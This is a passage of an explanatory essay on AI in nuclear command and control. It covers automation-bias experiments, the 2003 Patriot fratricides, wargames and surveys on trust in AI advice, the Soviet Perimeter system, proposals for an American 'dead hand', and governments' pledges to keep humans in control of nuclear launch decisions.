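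Delegation also requires leaders to give up control, which they usually dislike doing. It gets riskier as more people receive authority. If each officer had a one-in-1,000 chance of firing by mistake during a crisis (an invented figure), the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 1% with ten officers and about 5% with 50. Autocrats are also reluctant to delegate because they often distrust their own officers, and Horowitz thinks this distrust might draw them towards algorithms instead.

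The chain is hardest to break when conventional and nuclear forces share a command network. Suppose a radar both guides air defences and warns of nuclear attack. An opponent might destroy it just to get its bombers through. The radar's owner would lose part of its nuclear warning and could not be sure why. AI could make this more likely by nominating targets so quickly that nobody checks what else a radar or communications hub does. Horowitz, who is otherwise fairly sceptical about the chain, accepts that mixed networks could put nuclear systems at risk even in a purely conventional war. Submarines would help here too, but only if the state could still get orders to them.

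### Students who stopped watching the gauges

More time to decide helps little if people simply accept the machine's advice. Psychologists distinguish two errors that automation bias can cause. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's instruction without checking it, or despite better evidence against it.

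The best-known experiment is by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. They put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, details what appears to be the same experiment. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes, with 100 events that needed a response.

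The aid announced events and told the students what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Does not apply |
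| Correct responses, out of 100 | 89 | 84 |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The students with the aid still did better overall, because the aid was right most of the time. That trade-off may be worthwhile in a routine job. In nuclear warning, though, the harm from officers accepting a single false alarm could outweigh the benefit of thousands of correct responses, so average accuracy is a poor measure of whether an aid is safe.

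The students expected the aid to miss some events. On average they believed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map tended to follow more of its wrong instructions. Telling officers that a system makes mistakes may therefore do little good if they get used to relying on it to keep watch in their daily work.

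If officers accepted a machine's false alarms as often as these students followed its wrong instructions, they would stop only about one false alarm in three. This figure is only an illustration, because the students were doing an unfamiliar task for course credit, while warning officers train for theirs and know how serious a mistake could be.

### What helps people check

In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, the 96 who worked in pairs did no better at rejecting wrong instructions than the 48 who worked alone. On average, they followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, or 54%. If two people had each accepted wrong instructions independently at that rate, and acted only when both agreed, they would have followed about 29%. The result suggests that a second officer who watches the same screen and hears the same announcement may add much less protection than one who judges independently.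 However, only one student in each pair pressed the buttons, and the other was also doing multiplication problems.

Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction made no difference either, and telling students that they must check made no statistically significant difference. Teaching them about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 with ordinary training to 2.59, but did not reduce omission errors.

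Another of Skitka's studies suggests why people follow bad instructions. Seventy students read about an aircraft with an engine on fire. The computer indicated one engine and the gauges indicated the other, and the students read how reliable each source was. They mostly chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking at them and trusting the computer more.

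If that is right, a warning system that shows satellite and radar data side by side, with each source's record of errors, should produce fewer commission errors than one that shows only a conclusion. But the students were reading a scenario, which is much easier than monitoring live screens, and they had no time limit. Officers may also lack a second source as reliable as the simulator's gauges, which were always right.

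### Patriot in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system is an example of trained crews relying on automation with real weapons. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit by mistake. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous signals. Early studies, including Hawley's, found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, but ballistic missiles arrive too fast for operators to control every step. Hawley writes that after Patriot was used against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army became complacent and trusted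 the automatic mode too much.

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down. *Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005) reports that the three men aboard the two aircraft died. According to Hawley, Patriot engaged what it had classified as a ballistic missile only 11 times, including these two.

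After the first accident, commanders tried to put a person back in control. They left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made them ready. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he either did not know or had forgotten that the units below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired at the F/A-18.

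This accident is particularly relevant to nuclear command because an officer made a decision before the launch but thought it was a smaller decision than it was. A rule that a person must approve each step would not have prevented the accident unless that person also understood what the machine would do next.

Automation bias was only part of the problem. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty identification transponder, which should have signalled that the aircraft was friendly. The Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel found the systems had too much autonomy, but also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine Patriot's data with that from other sensors. But *Not by Widgets Alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that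 the general who asked for the Army's own review worried about "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and he objected when a board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order.

Patriot crews had far less time than a nuclear commander would, and fewer people to consult. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended well partly because officers at several command posts could compare their data. A state that removed those comparisons to save time would leave its nuclear commanders, like the Patriot crews, with fewer people to consult.

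### Does knowing about AI help?

Even if training reduces errors, a little familiarity with AI may increase them, according to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024). The paper reports a survey of about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds, they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The source was described as either extensively tested or still in testing.

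Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into one index. Those who scored lowest had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from AI, compared with 25% for those with moderate scores and 16% for those who scored highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as mild aversion to algorithms among people who know nothing about them, overconfidence among people who know a little, and better judgement among people who know more.

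The pattern fits their theory, but the differences are fairly small. Horowitz and Kahn chose at random whether the advice was right, so people who changed their answers sometimes corrected an error and sometimes made one. The best evidence that people with more background in AI judged the advice better comes from participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. When they switched after advice from AI, those with little background in AI were right about half the time, and those with a lot were right nearly 70% of the time.

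People also switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined less time with worse images, so the experiment can't show how much of this came from time pressure. Participants who had got every practice question right switched less often after AI advice (18%) than those who had got them all wrong (over 25%). Confidence can therefore lead people to reject bad advice, but also good advice.

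Participants followed the algorithm more often than the human analyst when the source was still in testing, but they followed the human more often when the source had been extensively tested.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a reasonable sample because fairly junior personnel do this kind of aircraft identification. That may be true, but the survey is a weak basis for predicting what a president would do. Its respondents faced no consequences, and other research has found that people grow more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise.

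### Experienced players and a rival's AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on two wargames, run in early 2023, that come closer to a nuclear crisis. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They led a fictional country, Green, whose ally was in a territorial dispute with Purple. Both countries had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability. CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups, which differed only in what they knew about Purple's AI. One group knew how extensively Purple used AI, while the other knew only that Purple had it.

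Purple followed a script that the players did not know about, and it escalated whatever they did. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. More than 60% of the players in each group combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomatic and economic, and none relied on military options alone. CSIS found no statistically significant difference in severity between the two groups' responses. Players in both groups sent extra surveillance flights even though they worried that Purple's automated warning systems might misread the flights as preparation for an attack.

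In the second round, Purple attacked bases in the allied country, killing four of Green's military advisers. Players had to choose which part of Purple's military network to attack. Those who knew about Purple's AI discussed attacking its decision-making systems to slow the crisis and give people a chance to respond. Players who did not know about it preferred to attack weapons. The difference between the two groups' preferences was not significant either. The reasoning is still worrying because an attack meant to buy time could look to Purple like an attempt to paralyse its command. Some players also feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from outdated information and giving worse advice.

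The third round brought much wider conventional strikes, including attacks on Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites. The groups again gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk, but this time their military responses differed significantly. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while those who didn't know about it chose a more aggressive conventional response, hoping to shock Purple into stopping.

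CSIS takes the results as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. The evidence is weak because 29 players are too few to detect anything but a large effect. If the groups were about equal in size and half the players in one chose a given option, the share in the other would have to differ by roughly 36 percentage points to be statistically significant. Members of each group also talked to one another, so one persuasive player could have influenced several choices. The one significant difference might also be due to chance, because CSIS made several comparisons. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more games, more non-American players and more variation in the rival's AI.

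Players in the games differed in what they knew about a rival's AI systems, but no machine advised them, so the games did not test reliance on AI. Neither state had reason to fear being disarmed, and because the rival was scripted, the games cannot show whether restraint would have ended the crisis. They do suggest that uncertainty about a rival's AI could make a conventional war more intense. If that war also damaged warning radars, as it did in the third round, it could unintentionally put pressure on nuclear forces.

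### Too much trust, then too little

Horowitz tries to reconcile the hopeful and pessimistic arguments by describing three stages in how users' trust in a military technology changes over time. During the early period of hype, users are most prone to automation bias. Accidents or disappointments then make them trust the technology less than they should, even as it improves. Finally, experience brings their trust into line with how well it performs, which he calls calibration.

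Distrust of technology can also do harm. Horowitz gives the example of the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature. The delay in adopting the newer rifles probably hurt their army's performance. In nuclear warning, officers who ignored a reliable system might miss its evidence that an alarm was false.

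Suppose a system correctly identifies 90 of every 100 false alarms as false. Officers who always believed it would be left with ten false alarms to deal with. If an earlier failure had led them to disregard it half the time, they would be left with 55. Those officers would still have other ways to check, but they would have thrown away half of the system's benefit at the moment when they most needed it. (The numbers are invented.)

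Horowitz adds that a little distrust may help protect against automation bias in missile warning. How much distrust is useful depends on whether the state could still retaliate if its officers doubted a warning of a real attack.

The three stages are a conceptual model, and Horowitz calls his graph of them "notional". He has not measured any country's trust in nuclear AI, and he acknowledges that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a cycle of hype and disappointment. An accident can send a technology back to an earlier stage, and people in the same organisation can be at different stages. His survey with Kahn fits part of the model, but it compared people with different backgrounds at one time rather than following them as they gained experience.

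Horowitz thinks the most dangerous situation is one where people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious reliability problems. He recommends teaching users what algorithms can and cannot do, which is consistent with Skitka's finding that training about automation bias reduced one kind of error.

Calibration will probably be harder in nuclear warning than in most other work because officers get so little feedback. The students in Skitka's experiment dealt with 100 events in little more than an hour, and many still relied too much on the aid. A warning officer may see only a few serious alarms in a career, none of them a real attack. Exercises can provide more practice, but officers may have to relearn how far to trust the software when programmers update it.

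## Automated retaliation and the credibility of threats

Officers who doubt a warning help protect a state from false alarms. But an attacker may hope that these officers, or their leaders, will also hesitate when the attack is real. A state could try to remove that hope by building a machine that retaliates without them.

### Why a leader might not retaliate

A threat of retaliation is meant to prevent an attack. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating will not undo the deaths, and it could lead an enemy with weapons in reserve to fire them at the cities it spared. An attacker who expects a leader to think this way has less to fear, even if all of the leader's missiles survive. This is a commitment problem, because the leader would be safer with a binding promise to retaliate but may not want to do so when the time comes.

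In a hypothetical example, an attacker expects to gain 40 from a first strike and to lose 100 if the victim retaliates. The attack looks worthwhile if the attacker puts the chance of retaliation below 40%. It would therefore attack if it thought a shaken government would retaliate only 30% of the time, but not if it faced a machine that would retaliate 95% of the time.

Schelling argued that giving up a choice can strengthen a threat. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other has to swerve to avoid a crash.

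Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance. If two climbers are roped together, neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die, but one can move closer to the edge and raise the risk of an accident until the other gives in. Similarly, a state that would never choose nuclear war over a disputed island could still take a step that creates a 2% risk of it. If its opponent values the island at 1 and rates nuclear war as a loss of 100, the opponent expects to lose 2 by holding out and only 1 by giving in. The state making the threat runs the same 2% risk, so it has to care more about the island, or at least seem to.

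Both ideas concern leaders who are alive but may be unwilling to act. Automation can also address the simpler problem of leaders being killed before they can respond. The Soviet Union seems to have built Perimeter mainly for that case.

### Perimeter

David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the system, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation" in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985. Schwartz and Horowitz and Horowitz describe how it worked in slightly different ways, but the usual account has five steps:

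1. In a crisis, Soviet leaders switch the system on. At other times it stays off.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detect one, the system checks for a working link to the leadership.
4. If there is no link, the system treats the leaders as dead and passes launch authority to a duty crew in a protected bunker.
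5. Command rockets take off and radio the launch order to the missiles that have survived.

Former officials disagree about whether the duty crew had any real choice. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, said in a 1992 interview that nobody would need to push a button and that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the command rockets (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995). When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Korobushin replied that it was switched off and was for use only in a crisis.

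Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who had spent over 30 years working on missiles, gave Hines and colleagues a different account. He said that he and his staff had designed this sensor trigger, and that his institute's director and the Communist Party's secretary for military industry had approved it. But according to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, who later described it as working, and the trigger "was never realized".

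Surikov denied that there was an automatic trigger, but he did not deny that there were command rockets. A system with sensors, rockets and a crew that makes the final decision would therefore fit both his account and the usual one. Hoffman also describes officers in a bunker who would have to make that decision, and says that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and thought it crazy. The version with a crew seems more likely, but the evidence is thin because both interview records come from notes and no outsider is known to have inspected the system.

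There is no public evidence that Perimeter uses machine learning. The checks in these accounts are simple if/then rules. Viktor Yesin, a retired general of the rocket forces, said in an interview quoted on the blog Russian Defense Policy that the system was working and had even improved. Perimeter can deliver an order after the leaders are dead, but Yesin added that it could launch only the missiles that survived an enemy's first strike.

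Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely. Korobushin said that satellites would detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but radar would confirm it only about 14 minutes before. Orders took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. A leader who wanted to fire before the first explosion would therefore have had less than 13 minutes after radar confirmation to decide. With Perimeter switched on, the leader could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Perimeter, saw this as a safeguard against hasty decisions.

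It would have worked only if the leader trusted the missiles and the rest of the command system to survive. Surikov said that knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not, and so preferred to strike first.

### Testing an automated threat on the British

Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. Participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. They first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read that he had threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries. In one version of this threat, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, he announced that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the missiles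 or aircraft. British and American intelligence confirmed that this system was on.

The first sample was 800 British adults in September 2023, and the second was about 1,060 in February 2024. Each participant in these two samples read one form of the explicit threat. The third sample, 117 members of the British parliament in October 2024, read both forms in random order. The first sample also read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz later dropped that sentence because a real system might have an override.

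When the threat was made explicit, the share of the first sample who thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. The effect on the MPs was smaller, and on average they put the chance of nuclear use at 34% after the vague warning and at about 39% after either explicit threat.

The effect of adding automation to an explicit threat was less consistent:

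| Sample | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it | Fear of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 adults | About 12 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% without automation | About 13 points higher |
| 1,060 adults | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference | Support for defying it about 9 points lower | No significant difference |

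Oddly, automation made the MPs more cautious without making them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. Or the MPs may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if a machine was involved. The experiment did not test either explanation.

Schwartz and Horowitz also suggest that fear of accidents could help the side making the threat by adding to the target's sense of danger. This is only partly convincing, because the accidents they asked about were launches that would happen even if NATO stayed behind the line. A risk that is the same either way gives NATO no reason to comply, unless Russia would switch the system off in return.

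Explicit threats had costs as well. Among the public they increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

It is uncertain how far these answers reflect what leaders would believe. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review of 162 paired experiments in which elites and the public nearly always reacted in the same direction, but other researchers have found wider gaps on nuclear questions. The MPs' answers are better evidence than the public's, although a 9-point difference among 117 MPs is only about ten people. The MPs also risked nothing by their answers, and they lacked the secret intelligence, advisers and possible line to Moscow that a prime minister would have.

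The scenario also differs quite a bit from the original commitment problem. Its aggressor is trying to keep defenders away, while a dead hand is meant to convince an attacker that its victim will retaliate. The experiment is therefore some evidence that automation can make people more cautious, but weak evidence that it would prevent a first strike.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue that the United States may need an automated response because its leaders would have less and less time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive and submarine-launched missiles about 15 minutes, but a RAND engineer they quote thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles could avoid detection for much of their flight. The president might be unable to decide and send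 an order before the attack damaged the command system.

Lowther and McGiffin consider three other responses to the short warning of an attack. The United States could build forces that can survive a surprise attack, perhaps including missiles moved by road and rail, but many Americans would die before it responded. It could strike first if intelligence showed an attack was coming. Or it could place missiles near its opponents' borders, giving those opponents the same short warning and a reason to negotiate.

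Under their fourth option, the president would approve responses in advance, and an AI system would detect an attack, choose the matching response and order it. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that this goes well beyond Perimeter, because the system would rely on its own assessment of the incoming threat. Perimeter also waits for nuclear explosions, whereas a system meant to respond before a missile lands six minutes after launch would have to act on warning alone. It would therefore be exposed to every kind of false alarm that early warning can produce.

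*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summarised Lowther and McGiffin's proposal as giving AI control over the launch button, but they are a little more cautious than that. They call AI "no panacea", note that a system cannot learn from repeated nuclear wars, and say their main concern is the shrinking time to decide, whichever option the country chooses.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replies that claims about hypersonic and cruise missiles exaggerate the threat. Over long distances, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more warning, though they may not know where it will land. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real but long-standing danger. He thinks Russia built its new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

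He also doubts that a machine would have good enough data. An opponent has an incentive to feed false information to American sensors before a war and to destroy them once it starts. A system that reacts strongly to missing data could fire by mistake, while one built to ignore the gaps may be no better than the people it replaces.

O'Brien would instead use mobile command posts, back-up communications, letters of last resort on submarines, and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. He does want AI to sort intelligence. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of a Soviet ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a base that stored nuclear warheads, and photographs of it unloading in Cuba. They did not connect the two sets until January 1963, after the missile crisis.

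O'Brien's reply seems more convincing about the remedy than about the threat. He concedes that Washington has long been vulnerable to cruise missiles, so the worry about losing the president is reasonable. But that worry is a reason to make sure that someone with authority survives. The United States also has little need to respond within six minutes, because its submarines at sea can retaliate hours or days later.

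### What automation would gain and lose

The following invented figures show how a system's design could change the balance. In 100,000 similar crises without automation, 100 lead to a deliberate nuclear attack. Another 1,000 produce a serious false alarm, and officers stop all but ten of these from causing a launch, for a total of 110 nuclear wars.

An automatic system that launches on warning might halve deliberate attacks from 100 to 50. But if it caught only 90% of 1,000 false alarms, it would cause 100 mistaken launches, and the total of deliberate attacks and mistaken launches would rise to 150. A system that waited for nuclear explosions might also halve deliberate attacks. If leaders trusted it enough to give up launch on warning, and it caused only one mistaken launch, the total would fall to 51.

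The gain is smaller for a state with a secure second strike, because attackers already expect it to retaliate. If such a state faced only ten deliberate attacks, halving them would prevent five wars, but the system that acts on warning would still cause 90 more mistaken launches than the officers would.

An override lets leaders stop the machine when an alarm is false, but they could also stop it after a real attack, and the attacker may hope that they will. Without an override, the threat is more credible, but nobody can correct a mistake. A state could allow its leaders to cancel a launch only before the first explosion, but its opponent would have to believe that they could not cancel it afterwards.

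It would be hard to convince an attacker that the machine is on. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but it can't show whether a launch program is running or has a hidden off switch. In the first example of this section, the attacker faced a 30% chance of retaliation from people and a 95% chance from a machine. If the attacker thinks there is only a 10% chance that the machine is on, it puts the overall chance of retaliation at about 37%, below the 40% needed to deter it. An owner that has turned the machine on still bears the full risk of an accident. It could prove its claim by revealing the design, but that would help hackers. An owner could also bluff and avoid the risk of an accident, which gives others a good reason to doubt such claims.

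Schwartz and Horowitz removed this doubt from their experiment by having intelligence agencies confirm that the system was on. The Soviet Union instead kept Perimeter secret. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* dates the system's start to 1985 but says it became an open secret only in 1993. Perimeter could not have deterred an attacker who didn't know about it. Lowther and McGiffin claim that once the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target Soviet leaders directly, but they give no date. The secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter was mainly meant to reassure Soviet leaders, since that did not require the Americans to know about it.

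If two rivals both automated retaliation, neither could choose to back down in a crisis. A mistaken launch by one could trigger the other's system, working as designed, before their leaders had time to talk. However, writing for the Arms Control Association in 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems.

### Nuclear weapons without a crew

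A person can still decide when to use an uncrewed vehicle that carries nuclear weapons, but what happens while it is travelling or waiting is a separate concern. In 2018 Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle, now called Poseidon, that would carry a very large nuclear weapon. Horowitz writes that it could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years, but that people disagree about whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. The United States decided against that option for its B-21. Robin Rand, who then led the Air Force command responsible for nuclear bombers, said in 2016 that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

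Poseidon would probably add more to Russia's ability to retaliate than to its ability to disarm the United States. It could destroy a coastal city, but O'Brien points out that it could not reach the nuclear headquarters in Nebraska and that an attack on submarine bases would miss the submarines at sea. By the logic of Ellsberg's threshold, such a weapon could be stabilising if its owner kept control of it.

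Keeping control is harder without a crew to notice and repair faults. If a state had 20 such vehicles at sea, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance (an invented figure) of a serious navigation or communication fault each month, the chance of at least one such fault in a year would be about 21%. Most faults would not cause an explosion, but an armed vehicle that drifted into foreign waters could look like the start of an attack.

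The owner also has to decide in advance what the vehicle should do if it loses contact. If it waits for an order, an opponent can neutralise it by cutting the link, but if it attacks, a broken antenna could start a war. A submarine crew in the same position can try another radio or listen for civilian broadcasts before concluding that their country has been destroyed.

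## AI in military command today and what governments have pledged

Most of the AI that armed forces have described in public does more ordinary work than Perimeter or Poseidon, such as watching computer networks, sorting images and drafting text. Nearly all the detailed evidence is American, because American commanders have to justify their spending to Congress. Other governments have published promises to keep people in control but very little about the AI systems they use, and they may have some they haven't disclosed.

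### Five jobs in nuclear command

"AI in nuclear command" can refer to software that does very different jobs. Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, explains that American doctrine divides nuclear command into five functions: managing the forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, making decisions, and directing the forces afterwards. Mistakes by software that helps manage the forces by scheduling missile repairs might put a missile out of service for a week, while mistakes by monitoring software that interprets an opponent's troop movements could make an exercise look like preparation for war.

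The evidence also varies in strength. A commander may testify that a system is in use, that it is being tested, or only that the command intends to have one. Outside experts infer what else might exist. In August 2026, the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, an appeal to supporters, claimed that nuclear-armed states were rapidly integrating AI into their nuclear weapons operations, but it named no systems. The association's factsheet from a month earlier fits the public evidence better. It described rapid adoption in military operations generally and only "potentially" in NC3.

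### What American commanders have told Congress

In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". He added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. His statement of intent was broad enough to cover anything from searching documents to comparing strike options.

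A year later, Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the country's land-based missiles and nuclear bombers, already seemed to be using machine learning. In the NC3 section of *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026), its commander, General Stephen Davis, wrote that the command was using it to monitor its networks and defend them against intrusions and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a network until it stops working. He promised that a human would always be in control.

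Davis did not say how much of the network the software covers, or whether it can act without an operator. If the software can cut off suspicious connections, it could block a real order, especially in a nuclear crisis, when traffic would look unusual. As a hypothetical example, if it wrongly blocked one message in a million in peacetime and one in 1,000 in a crisis, a network carrying 10,000 messages a day would lose about one message every 100 days in peacetime and ten a day in a crisis.

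In September 2025, between these two statements, Shanahan wrote that no nuclear-armed state was known to be planning to put AI directly into its NC3. He seems to have meant software that assesses attacks or handles launch orders, not network defence, although American practice may instead have changed over the following seven months. He also expected AI to enter NC3 over the next decade and to play a larger part in supporting decisions.

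Davis also described a Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System, which merges older planning programs into one tool that staff can use together in real time. He did not mention any AI in it. Having a single tool would make it easier to add software that writes and compares options, but that is speculation.

Old systems and caution about AI both slow its adoption by the American military. Davis wrote that the president still relies on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) built on Cold War-era architecture, and Shanahan counts more than 100 separate NC3 systems in the Air Force alone. Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, says American forces hesitate to adopt AI in critical systems because they may be unable to test it fully.

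### The conventional systems that feed nuclear decisions

AI can also influence a nuclear decision without being part of NC3. Shanahan's example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that uses computer vision to identify objects in images. He also points to language models that staff use to define a problem or analyse a mission. American government departments are piloting such models. Shanahan considers these models a more immediate danger than most people realise, because he thinks they are still too unreliable and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions.

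A warning that intelligence is uncertain can get lost as a report passes through several offices on its way to the president. In a hypothetical example, an image classifier identifies a convoy as missile launchers with 60% confidence. An analyst includes this in a report, a language model summarises the report, a second office merges the summary with others, and an adviser briefs the president. If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of preserving the warning that the identification is uncertain, the warning has about a 41% chance of reaching the president. Human staff also lose caveats, but they can usually say where a claim came from if someone asks. Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

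The Pentagon also plans to connect conventional and nuclear command. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a strategy published in 2022 for sharing data among all the American armed services. Sensors collect information, software helps to make sense of it, and commanders act on it. AI is most important in the second stage, where it would organise and analyse the data. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

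This integration could make it easier for officers to recognise that a missile launch belongs to a conventional battle, because they would see conventional and nuclear forces on the same screen. But an error in the conventional system could also reach nuclear staff more quickly, and an attack on the shared network would threaten both systems. The plan indicates what the Pentagon wants but does not show that the connections already work.

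### How well do conventional aids perform?

There is little public evidence about how well these networks perform as a whole. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the US Government Accountability Office recommended in 2025 that the Pentagon develop a framework to guide its investment in the programme and measure its progress, as well as a way to share lessons learned. This suggests the Pentagon did not yet have an adequate way to judge whether years of work had improved command.

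Defence contractors already sell software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes how soldiers should carry out a strike. Several contractors have partnered with leading AI companies, and Fujimoto and Benz think the newest models will probably be added to existing military tools.

The Patriot air defense system has one of the better-documented records. It misidentified two friendly aircraft as missiles over Iraq in 2003, but it engaged too few targets in that war to give a reliable error rate. Because it is an older automated system, its record is an even weaker basis for estimating the error rate of a modern image classifier.

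Even excellent results in conventional war would be weak evidence of how well a system would perform in nuclear use. If a targeting aid correctly identified 950 of 1,000 vehicles, its true accuracy on similar vehicles would probably be between about 93% and 96%. But if only ten of those vehicles were mobile missile launchers, its true error rate on launchers could be as high as 26%, even if it identified all ten correctly. The opponent may also have hidden its launchers less carefully in a conventional war than it would before a nuclear strike.

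The hardest judgements in a nuclear crisis are about an opponent's intentions. A drone operator can often check afterwards whether a vehicle was a tank, but it is hard to check whether an opponent's leaders were about to attack, especially if the crisis ended peacefully. A system's good record of identifying vehicles therefore provides almost no evidence about how well it, or another system attached to it, would judge intentions.

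### What is known outside the United States

Russia has the longest documented history of automating parts of nuclear command, but Perimeter is rule-based, and outsiders disagree about Poseidon's status. Neither system is evidence that Russia uses machine learning in NC3. In official statements, Russia describes limits on AI in broad terms and does not say which systems it uses.

In its 2022 Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, the British government promised to keep political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". This wording leaves open whether Britain uses AI in these systems. The statements from China, France, India and Pakistan concern human control, and none describes an AI system in use.

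American testimony is a poor guide to which country is ahead, because the United States is more open about its projects than other countries are. If it discloses one project in five and another country discloses none, an observer might see four American projects and no foreign ones even if both countries had 20.

### What seven governments have promised

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government, recommended that major powers affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Since then seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made a statement of this kind, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) collects the statements,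 whose wording differs considerably. Governments made several of them for conferences that review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

| Government and date | Where it made the statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | Defence AI strategy | Nuclear weapons, at the political level and at all times |
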